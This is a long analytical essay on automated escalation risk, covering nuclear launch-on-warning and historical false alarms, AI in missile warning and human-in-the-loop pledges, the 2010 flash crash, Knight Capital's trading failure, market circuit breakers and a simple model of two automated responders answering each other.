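Insiders objected from the start. Around 1960, analysts for the National Security Council pointed out that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled, and they doubted that doctrine would allow anyone to fire one on a sensor reading alone. A witness recalled Robert McNamara telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary, even if it then needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles. With a force that large, the country could wait out an attack, lose most of its missiles and still retaliate. A 1978 Pentagon study acknowledged that a president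 could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but concluded that policy should not require such a quick decision.

The option entered the American war plan anyway on October 1, 1979. William Odom, an Army officer on the White House staff, asked for its removal that autumn. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that the missiles were under attack, and that the option would mostly hit Soviet silos that were already empty. The National Security Archive thinks his memorandum probably went no further than his boss, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski.

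Launch on warning was officially one option among several, and a directive that Reagan signed said the United States would not rely on it in an "irrevocable manner". People who worked in the system describe it as closer to a default. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that military planners never accepted riding out an attack and built a process that drove the president toward launching first. Officers call this "jamming" the president. Blair himself practised launching on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, years before the war plan included it as an option.

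Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 current and former officials and experts, say instead that a launch is possible but never presumed. But they also report that the military has recently rewritten its conference scripts to be more conversational and "less interrogative", and that training had focused on a large-scale attack. This suggests that Butler's description was fair for the Cold War. In 1914, the Russian generals similarly shaped the Tsar's choice by having no plan ready for the option he preferred.

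Less is known about the Soviet side. American intelligence concluded in the late 1970s that up to 70 percent of Soviet land-based missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the country's sensors improved. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, denies that the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning posture.

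### Four false alarms

On November 9, 1979, a few weeks after Odom wrote his memorandum, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded a test scenario into the live warning system. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. The first missiles from submarines would have landed within about fifteen minutes. A rule required duty officers to check the warning with the satellite and radar stations, so they held a conference and contacted the stations directly. None of the stations' independent sensors had detected a launch, and after about six minutes the officers ruled out an attack.

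The alarm of June 3, 1980 came from a faulty computer chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to other headquarters. To test the line, the equipment constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Officers at the Strategic Air Command saw two missiles from submarines, then hundreds, and bomber crews started their engines. Again the apparent attack left perhaps fifteen minutes. But the numbers kept changing erratically, different headquarters saw different totals, and NORAD's own sensors showed nothing. The procedure and the sensors worked as they had in November, though the implausible data also helped. The fault returned three days later, and technicians then traced it to the chip.

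Robert Gates, later the secretary of defense, describes in his memoirs how one of these alarms nearly reached the president. Odom called Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to wake Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. The time of the calls fits the June 1980 alarm better than the November 1979 one, which came in mid-morning. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later, so the details may be unreliable.

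In the Soviet case of September 26, 1983, the sensor was wrong. A new satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more, because it had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust. The duty officer at the control center south of Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a little under half an hour before the missiles would have landed, and only a few minutes before his superiors needed his assessment. Soviet ground radars could not yet have seen a real missile, so Petrov relied on his own judgment and reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system, but also that he had been far from certain. Radar later found nothing.

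On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators picked up a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, and it was larger than the research rockets the operators were used to. On radar it resembled a submarine-launched American missile, which could have reached Moscow in ten to fifteen minutes. Norway had notified the Russian government weeks earlier, under a rule meant to prevent such alarms, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who talked to his military chiefs with his nuclear briefcase open. The alarm ended after several minutes of tracking, when the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin announced the episode himself the next day, during an unpopular war in Chechnya, and some specialists suspect that he made it sound more dangerous than it was.

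### Was it one man or the system?

When Petrov, whom many accounts credit with saving the world, received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations objected that neither country could have decided to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system. It said that data from radars, satellites and intelligence would all have had to indicate an attack. The Russian government had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with Podvig's view of Soviet planning. For a false report from Petrov to lead to a launch, his superiors would have had to order it before radar could show that no missiles were coming, or ignore the radar data once they had it.

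Petrov's judgment still mattered, because the generals above him began with a report of a malfunction rather than a report of war. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Nobody knows whether the generals would have waited for radar that night or whether Petrov prevented a war, so it is safer to say that he removed a risk whose size nobody can estimate.

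The American record supports the case for the layers. Chambers and colleagues state that officers identified every past false missile warning as false before it came to a presidential decision. Blair, who wants to abolish launch on warning, agrees that even the really close calls of the Cold War never reached the president. But he writes that the number of missile launches to track has grown since then, and that officers have notified presidents of ambiguous threats multiple times.

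A good record in peacetime does not show that the layers would work in a crisis. One of the American checks is whether an attack makes sense in the current international situation. In peacetime that check is a reason to doubt a warning, but after a week of fighting between the two countries it would be a reason to believe it. Chambers and colleagues also expect that an enemy would have degraded the warning sensors by the time a large nuclear attack became likely. Silence from a radar station would then be weaker evidence that no attack was coming.

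The layers are also less independent than engineers once hoped. Cold War analysts at the defense contractor McDonnell Douglas called the chance of a false alarm from any one system negligible, and the chance of two matching ones infinitesimal. That may be right for sensors that fail separately, but in 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked, and the errors arose in the computers and communications equipment that relayed their reports. The 1979 alarm came from a test scenario designed to look like a real attack, so its warnings were consistent with each other. Officers were able to identify it as false because they could bypass the display and check with each sensor station directly.

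### Taking missiles off alert

Blair calls a six-minute deadline for such a decision ridiculous. He would eliminate both the silo-based missiles and the policy of launch on warning, protect the command network, and rely on submarines, which can wait months for an order. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) more modestly proposes taking missiles off high alert so that no one can fire them within minutes. It argues that high alert raises the chance of a mistaken launch, especially when tension between the United States and Russia is growing.

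War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that the option to launch early makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely only when the alarm is false, because the United States will retaliate against a real attack whether or not it can launch early. This is a strong point about whether a president would fire, but it does not settle how many weapons would be left to fire, which was the reason planners wanted the option.

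Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, describes how critics accused both countries of having launch on warning as their policy in practice, and how defenders replied with an argument based on deterrence. The best-known part of that argument is that a government that has taken its missiles off alert will want to put them back on alert when a crisis begins, and its opponent will see this happening. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy concluded that the opponent would then have an incentive to attack before the process was complete. A year earlier, a bipartisan commission led by two former defense secretaries, William Perry and James Schlesinger, had rejected taking missiles off alert. Chambers and colleagues endorse both conclusions.

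The feared race to re-alert resembles July 1914, when governments overestimated what a head start would gain them. The race would be dangerous only if striking early gained something large, which depends on whether submarines could survive to retaliate. Chambers and colleagues say that nobody can at present threaten American submarines on patrol and that Russia could not avoid heavy retaliation. If so, an attack on half-ready silos would gain little, but by the same reasoning the president gains little from being able to launch the missiles in those silos quickly.

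They have a better argument for keeping the silos. Without them, an enemy could aim at a small number of bomber and submarine bases instead of hundreds of targets spread over several thousand square miles. The silos can serve that purpose even if nobody launches from them on warning. A president could keep the missiles ready but order the military to stop planning and training for early launch. That would avoid a race to re-alert, because the missiles would stay on alert. But Moscow could not verify the change, and a later president could reverse it in a day. Physical changes, such as removing a part that takes hours to replace, are easier to verify but would start the race. Retiring the silo missiles avoids both problems, but then everything depends on submarines remaining hard to find.

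George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks, and Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture.

### AI in warning and command

Software has helped to detect and track missiles for decades. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes what militaries and researchers now want AI to add. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Other proposed systems would compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or monitor sensor readings for signs of a fault. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for a system that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss.

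Some of this would probably have helped with the historical alarms. A program trained to recognize rocket exhaust might have rejected the sunlit clouds of 1983, and a fault detector might have caught the chip that wrote twos at random in 1980. Software might not have helped in 1979 or 1995. The 1979 scenario imitated a real attack, so a program trained to recognize attacks might well have confirmed it. The 1995 rocket was of an unfamiliar type, and software that compared it with known launches could have made the same mistake as the radar operators. A system that merges every source into one assessment could also make it harder for officers to question each station separately, which is how they exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980.

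Sensors can be adjusted to give fewer false reports, but the rate is never zero, according to a 2011 Strategic Command manual examined in Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, commanders accept more false reports to get faster warnings, because the usual response is to take cover. The manual allows little room for error in warnings of an attack on the United States. AI may improve this trade-off between speed and accuracy, but somebody still has to choose a setting, and a model tuned for the battlefield would have the wrong setting for warning the president. Outsiders cannot easily judge the results, because the protocols for testing AI in nuclear command remain opaque, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

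Sources differ on how far AI has moved into nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on protecting nuclear command networks from hackers continues. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI is already entering nuclear operations through intelligence, targeting and decision support. Both can be right, because the intelligence that AI helps analyze for other purposes also informs a president's decisions about nuclear weapons.

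Official policies mostly concern the launch decision. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined that commitment the same year. In December 2024 Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. China agreed publicly with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control. Russia has made no comparable pledge and inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on a launch order if the leadership is dead.

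The promise by the United States, Britain and France covers "informing" the launch decision as well as making it. But no government has explained what a human must do at the informing stage. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that the nuclear states have no agreed definition of a human in the loop and no way to hold one another to it. A president who spent two minutes reading a machine's assessment and then approved a launch would satisfy most of these statements.

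Supporters of AI in warning systems hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time. Chambers and colleagues accept that leaders could use saved minutes to consult, but calculate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes, because missile flight time sets the limit. They see more promise in forces and command posts that can survive an attack, and in advisers who have rehearsed.

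The history of the warning satellites casts doubt on how any saved minutes would be used. When satellites joined the radars in the early 1970s, warning of an attack by land-based missiles rose from about fifteen minutes to nearly thirty. The extra time helped officers disprove the alarm of 1979, but it also made launch on warning practical, and by the end of the decade the option was in the war plan. The president had been expected to ride out an attack because there was no time to do anything else, but now had a deadline for deciding whether to launch. Blair describes a similar effect today, in which officers try to relieve the pressure on the president by starting the emergency process earlier, when they know less about what the sensors have seen.

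## How did trading algorithms crash a market, and what stopped them?

No government has launched nuclear missiles on a false warning, so anyone judging the safeguards has to work from near misses. Financial markets have a fuller record, because rival firms' trading programs react to one another all day, they have gone badly wrong more than once, and the exchanges log every trade.

The best-known failure is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) describes how the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes, and no economic news explained either move. The recovery began just after an exchange's computers paused trading in one product for five seconds.

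### Thirteen minutes of selling

That product was the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and one contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Two federal regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes their joint report of September 2010.

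Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By early afternoon, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed Financial, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about twenty minutes, whereas a sale of similar size that the company had made within the previous year, partly by hand, had taken five hours.

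The program was a pre-authorized response triggered by trading volume. The rule made sense if heavy trading meant that many investors were ready to buy. But volume is only a sign of willing buyers, just as a lost U-2 was only a sign of what Moscow wanted, and on May 6 volume was misleading.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first to buy the fund's contracts. They avoid holding much for long, and after accumulating about 3,300 contracts, they sold some 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, competing with the fund to sell. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in those minutes. They also traded nearly 140,000 contracts, mostly without changing what they held overall. All of this trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

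To see how the loop worked, suppose the fund sells S contracts in one minute, each changes hands k times in that minute, and unrelated trading adds a steady volume O. The program will then sell 0.09 × (kS + O) in the next minute. If k is 1, its sales settle at about 10 percent of O. If k is 5, they settle at about 16 percent, which is two-thirds faster, even though no new buyer has arrived. Above k = 11, they would grow without limit. The real loop was probably well short of that, since fast traders made up only about a third of the volume, but their repeated trading of the same contracts still made the program sell faster.

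By 2:45 hardly anyone except the fast traders was buying. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The index fell another 1.7 percent in those seconds, and standing orders to buy dropped to $58 million, about 1 percent of the morning's level.

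### A five-second halt

At 2:45:28 a safeguard called stop logic halted trading in the E-mini. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain how it works in *The Flash Crash*. Many investors place stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. One sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. When CME's computers calculated that a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent, they suspended trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during that time, but no order could execute. The exchange then held an auction, as it does at the start of each day, to set a single reopening price.

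When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery came from buyers returning rather than from the largest seller leaving. The regulators concluded that the halt had given traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset, and the recovery followed the halt closely enough to support this. Still, the E-mini was cheap by then, so the price might have recovered without the halt, and one event cannot rule that out.

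Five seconds is too short for a person to find out what is happening and decide what to do, so the halt contained no pause point in the sense used for Kennedy or Petrov. The halt was itself a pre-authorized response, which the exchange had approved long before and which ran without anyone having to approve it at the time. A circuit breaker is a pre-authorized rule that halts or slows an automated process when a measurement passes a set limit.

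In the market for individual shares, people did have time to think that afternoon, but trading got worse. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets had been buying cheap E-minis and selling shares, which spread the fall in prices from Chicago to New York. Many firms' systems reached their own limits and shut down, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They wondered whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them exposed, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some firms offered worse prices, some traded a few shares by hand, and some stopped bidding altogether.

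Each of these decisions was prudent, but together they removed the buyers. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, since the only orders left were placeholders that dealers had entered because they were required to quote a price. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had taken place at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' earlier prices, and the exchanges cancelled those trades that evening.

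The two markets probably differed more in who paused than in how long the pause lasted. Everyone in Chicago stopped at the same moment and restarted through one auction, while each firm in New York stopped when it reached its own limits and the others kept trading in a thinner market.

### The dispute over the cause

Regulators and researchers still disagree about who was to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues had the CFTC's records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which had handled about a third of the volume on the earlier days. They compared how these traders' holdings changed as the price moved, second by second. The relationship between holdings and price was the same during the crash as before it, but it changed for the slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day.

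This only partly clears the fast traders, though it is often taken as clearing them. The finding is that they did nothing unusual, and on ordinary days too they bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, slightly ahead of everyone else. On May 6 they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, and the price dropped further as they sold. Kirilenko and colleagues attribute the crash to limited capacity. The fast traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, and one customer wanted to sell 75,000. The flash crash is a close financial counterpart of inadvertent escalation, because an engineer who tested each program separately would have found it working as designed.

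Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* emphasizes the links between markets. It offers what it calls suggestive evidence that the traders who normally keep Chicago and New York prices in line stopped doing so. The fund could then sell only to buyers in Chicago, which made the sale far more expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. Nanex, a data company, had argued that the fund never sold so aggressively.

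CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, maintained that its market had stayed orderly. It pointed out that at the height of the crash, price swings in the E-mini were as small as a fifth of those in the main New York fund that tracks the same index. But CME had a reputation to protect, and it put the height of the crash at about 2:45 to 2:50, mostly after its own trading halt. The figure may therefore be better evidence that the halt worked than that the market was deep.

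In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a house near Heathrow Airport. He used a program for spoofing, or placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply and demand. The program kept four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price approached. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), it ran for more than four hours on May 6, 2010, and changed its orders over 81,000 times. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29 percent of all the sell orders on display. Sarao pleaded guilty, accepted penalties of more than $38 million and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)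 reports that a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government find other cheats.

An admission in a settlement is weak evidence of what moved a market. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 New York time, five minutes before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues, who examined the trading by the millisecond, found it "highly unlikely" that the spoofing caused the crash, according to Fortune (2016). Sarao may well have reduced liquidity when traders were already nervous. But if one person with a home computer could crash the market, it would already have been close to crashing.

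### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

It took several firms to cause the flash crash, but on August 1, 2012, Knight Capital nearly ruined itself on its own. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong.

In late July Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one, and nobody checked. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had not used since 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into many smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that they added up to the full amount. In 2005 programmers had moved the counter and never retested Power Peg. The new software reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

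When the market opened at 9:30, orders with that switch set reached the eighth server, which began to buy and sell with no way to detect when an order was complete. Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold but did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

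Knight had several safeguards, but they did not stop the unwanted orders. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not usually look at them. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no mechanism stopped the orders when the account passed it. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool gave no automatic alarm, lagged when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so whoever watched it had to remember them.

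Senior staff noticed the growing position as soon as the market opened. They had the authority and the means to stop the program, and 45 minutes is longer than any president would have to decide whether to launch. But the account held positions from several sources, and staff could not tell where these came from. They also had no rule about when to disconnect a system they did not understand, so the technicians looked for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started on those as well.

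Knight's staff were on the loop, but they tried to diagnose the problem before stopping the system. Disconnecting first was certain to be expensive because Knight handled a tenth of the market, and at 9:35 it was still unclear how much waiting would cost. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit, but the firm had not extended this safeguard to the system that sent its orders to market.

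Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not check whether others could send out mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks. The SEC had adopted the rule six months after the flash crash.

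### Three kinds of circuit breaker

American exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers after October 19, 1987, when the Dow fell more than 22 percent in a day. The breakers did not halt trading on May 6, 2010, because the Dow's fall did not quite reach the lowest threshold, 10 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have triggered a halt after 2:30 in the afternoon.

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the SEC approved pauses for single stocks within weeks of the crash. The pauses applied on every American exchange at once, so trading could not move from one to another. In 2013, price bands known as limit up-limit down replaced them, and the thresholds for market-wide halts were lowered. The table compares these rules with CME's stop logic and the circuit breaker China tried in 2016.

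| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CME stop logic for the E-mini (as in 2010) | Stop orders would move the price more than 6 index points | No trades for 5 seconds, then an auction |
| Single-stock pause (2010) | 10% move within 5 minutes | 5-minute halt on all US exchanges |
| Price bands (since 2013) | For most large stocks, 5% from the average of the last 5 minutes | No trades outside the band; 5-minute halt if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
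| US market-wide breaker (since 2013) | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | 15-minute halt at 7% and at 13%; market closes for the day at 20% |
| China (January 2016) | CSI 300 index down 5% or 7% | 15-minute halt at 5%; market closes for the day at 7% |

Unlike the other rules, price bands let trading continue at reasonable prices and block only trades at extreme prices, such as penny trades like those of 2010.

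Halting one part of a connected system can remove information that other parts need. This happened on August 24, 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after a rout in China. Under the price bands, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, many of them funds that hold a basket of shares. Dealers price such a fund from the shares inside it. With some of those shares paused or not yet trading, dealers could not tell what the funds were worth and stayed away, so some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

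The market-wide breaker had its first real test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On March 9, 12, 16 and 18, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent, triggering a fifteen-minute halt each time. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Its members run and use the system, so this was not an independent judgment, but trading did reopen smoothly after each halt, and the index never reached the 13 percent threshold.

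The halts did not end the declines. The index closed 7.6 percent down on March 9, 9.5 percent down on the 12th and 12 percent down on the 16th. It finished above the level at which trading had stopped only on the 18th. That is about what one would expect if investors were selling because of a pandemic, since a fifteen-minute halt would not remove their reason to sell. In 2010, by contrast, the price was wrong, and a short interruption was enough for buyers to notice.

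### The magnet effect

The main argument against circuit breakers is that traders who see a halt coming will rush to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that investors who fear being locked in trade earlier, which makes prices swing more and a halt more likely. In a later model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, volatility also rises as a halt approaches, because investors who disagree about the future cut their borrowing and the more pessimistic among them then set the price.

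China's breaker looks like the classic example. It took effect on January 4, 2016, the first trading day of the year. That afternoon the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 5 percent, and trading stopped for fifteen minutes. Within minutes of reopening, the index was down 7 percent and the market closed for the day. The same thing happened on the morning of January 7, when the fall from 5 to 7 percent took about two minutes after trading resumed. Investors could trade for less than fifteen minutes that day. The Chinese regulator suspended the breaker that evening and acknowledged a magnet effect.

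After the first halt in China, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market until the next day, so investors had a reason to sell before they were trapped. In the United States, the second halt comes a further six points after the first, and it also lasts only fifteen minutes. Falls of 5 percent had been fairly common in China during the previous summer's slump, so the rule was likely to take effect often.

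Chinese investors that week feared not only the circuit breaker but also the falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Shanghai's main index fell more than 5 percent on January 11 and more than 6 percent on January 26, when no circuit breaker was in force. The month's losses can therefore be explained without the magnet effect, although the speed of the second fall on January 7 is still hard to explain without it.

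Studies of single stocks suggest that the length of the stop matters. In Taiwan, where a stock could not trade beyond its daily limit for the rest of the session, David Cho and colleagues found in 2003 that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no such effect on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to an auction lasting about five minutes. Traders lose little by waiting five minutes, so they do not have much reason to rush to trade before the limit is reached. March 2020 adds only limited evidence, because three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening bell, before traders had much chance to trade ahead of them.

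### What a halt depends on

*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, treats the 2010 crash as a warning about military AI and proposes circuit breakers for the battlefield. It calls fast trading programs the primary drivers of the crash, which is more than the trading records support. But it does identify the main obstacle to its proposal, which is that nobody has the central control over a war that an exchange has over its market.

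CME could stop the E-mini because every trade in it passed through CME's computers. Traders could not continue trading it elsewhere. American shares trade on many exchanges, so a regulator with power over all of them had to impose a common rule. Two hostile states have no equivalent exchange or regulator that can halt them both. Each government can halt its own forces if it has connected its limits to the switch that stops them, which Knight had not done, but it cannot halt the other side's.

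Markets can also undo some of the damage. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of May 6 the same evening, and money lost on the trades that stood could be repaid. Knight survived its 45 minutes of losses because investors put in new capital. Some military steps can also be reversed. Reservists can go home, as they did in 1913, and aircraft can turn back. But a missile strike on a ship can't be undone, so a military halt would have to come before the first serious damage, while the exchange in 2010 could wait until the price had collapsed.

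A trader also gains nothing by ignoring a halt, because a sale needs a buyer and all the buyers have stopped too. But an attack doesn't need its target's cooperation, so if only one side's systems pause, the other side gains ground. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law admits that an aggressor might reach its goals while staying just below the threshold, and accepts that defenders might suffer short-term defeats in return for keeping a skirmish from becoming a war. The magnet effect is another danger, because a commander who expects a halt within the hour, and expects to be worse off once it begins, has a reason to strike now. Joffre made the same argument for mobilizing in 1914, and China's experience suggests that a long freeze would encourage early strikes more than a short one.

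A halt needs a trigger that everyone can observe and nobody disputes. An exchange can use the price, a single number that it produces itself. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests measuring escalation by the number of combatants, the spread of the front and the variety of weapons in use, but governments at war conceal all three.

In May 2010, some traders could also profit from pushing the price back up. Once trading stopped, they could see how cheap the E-mini had become, and the recovery didn't require them to agree with one another. Nobody profits in this way from restoring peace after a mistaken attack, and the attack itself gives the other side a real reason to fight. The fifteen-minute halts of March 2020 may be a closer comparison to a military crisis, because the reasons for selling remained when trading resumed.

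## What happens when two automated responders answer each other?

When the automated systems of two hostile states start answering each other, no higher authority can stop them the way an exchange can halt trading. They stop only if one state gives way or the weapons run out. A simple model shows how much could happen before then and which numbers that depends on.

### From one event to an exchange of fire

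Suppose two states patrol a disputed strait, and each has given its defenses a standing rule for responding automatically. A drone from the first state loses its satellite navigation signal near the second state's ships. The cause could be a fault or jamming. Under the first state's rule, this counts as jamming, so its system jams the ships' radar. The second state's system treats the blinded radar as the start of an attack and fires at the source of the jamming. The first state's system detects the incoming fire and shoots at the ship that fired.

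Only the first event in this chain is ambiguous. By the third step, both sides have attacked, and each has good evidence that the other did. Better sensors could therefore prevent the chain from starting but would do little to stop it later.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes a hypothetical clash in which an uncrewed American combat aircraft identifies the radar of an automated Chinese air defense system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines, along with the logs that might have shown why each one acted, and each government accuses the other of starting it.

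### How many replies, and how large?

The number of automated responses before anyone can intervene is the time someone with authority needs to understand and stop the exchange, divided by the time one system needs to detect an action and respond. If those times are five minutes and two seconds, there will be 150 responses, 75 from each side. People have taken longer than five minutes in real incidents. NORAD's officers took about six minutes to dismiss the false alarm of November 1979, and Knight Capital's staff took 45 minutes to stop its faulty trading system.

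Requiring a person to approve each shot may still leave nobody time to understand the exchange as a whole. If an operator takes three seconds to press a button, t rises from 2 seconds to 5, and 60 replies still go out in the five minutes.

The reply ratio, r, is the severity of a response divided by the severity of the act that triggered it. If the first act has severity S, the nth reply has severity S × rⁿ. The table shows reply severity as a multiple of S, assuming a reply every two seconds.

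| Reply ratio | After 10 replies (20 seconds) | After 50 replies (100 seconds) | After 150 replies (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | almost nothing |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 1.6 million |

When each response does less harm than the one before it, the exchange eventually dies out. The total harm is S / (1 − r), where S is the harm of the first act and r is the ratio of each response's harm to that of the previous one. At a ratio of 0.9, the two sides together inflict ten times the harm of the first act. At a ratio of exactly 1, the responses stay the same size and continue indefinitely.

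Trying to match each blow exactly can cause escalation, though a government might think it safe. Suppose both sides do this and each overestimates the last blow by 10 percent. Every reply is then 10 percent larger than the act it answers, so the true ratio is 1.1 and the severity doubles about every 15 seconds. Each side's records would still show that it had only matched what it measured.

This effect requires errors that are biased toward overestimation. Random errors would not produce it, since an overestimate of 10 percent followed by an underestimate of 10 percent gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, a slight decrease. There are reasons to expect the bias. A designer who is more afraid of missing an attack than of exaggerating one will build it in, and a target counts all the damage it suffers, including what the attacker did not intend.

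The two sides can respond at different ratios. Each time both sides have replied once, the severity of the exchange is multiplied by the product of their ratios. If one state responds at 0.8 times the severity of what it received and its opponent responds at 1.2 times, the product is 0.96 and the exchange shrinks. If the opponent responds at 1.3 times, the product is 1.04 and the exchange grows, even though the first state always responds less severely than it was hit.

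### A biology book for 23 million dollars

Two Amazon booksellers accidentally tested this in the spring of 2011. Used copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology, started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes checking the page repeatedly until the pattern was clear. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

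Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small amount. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have it and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy, so its own price had to be higher.

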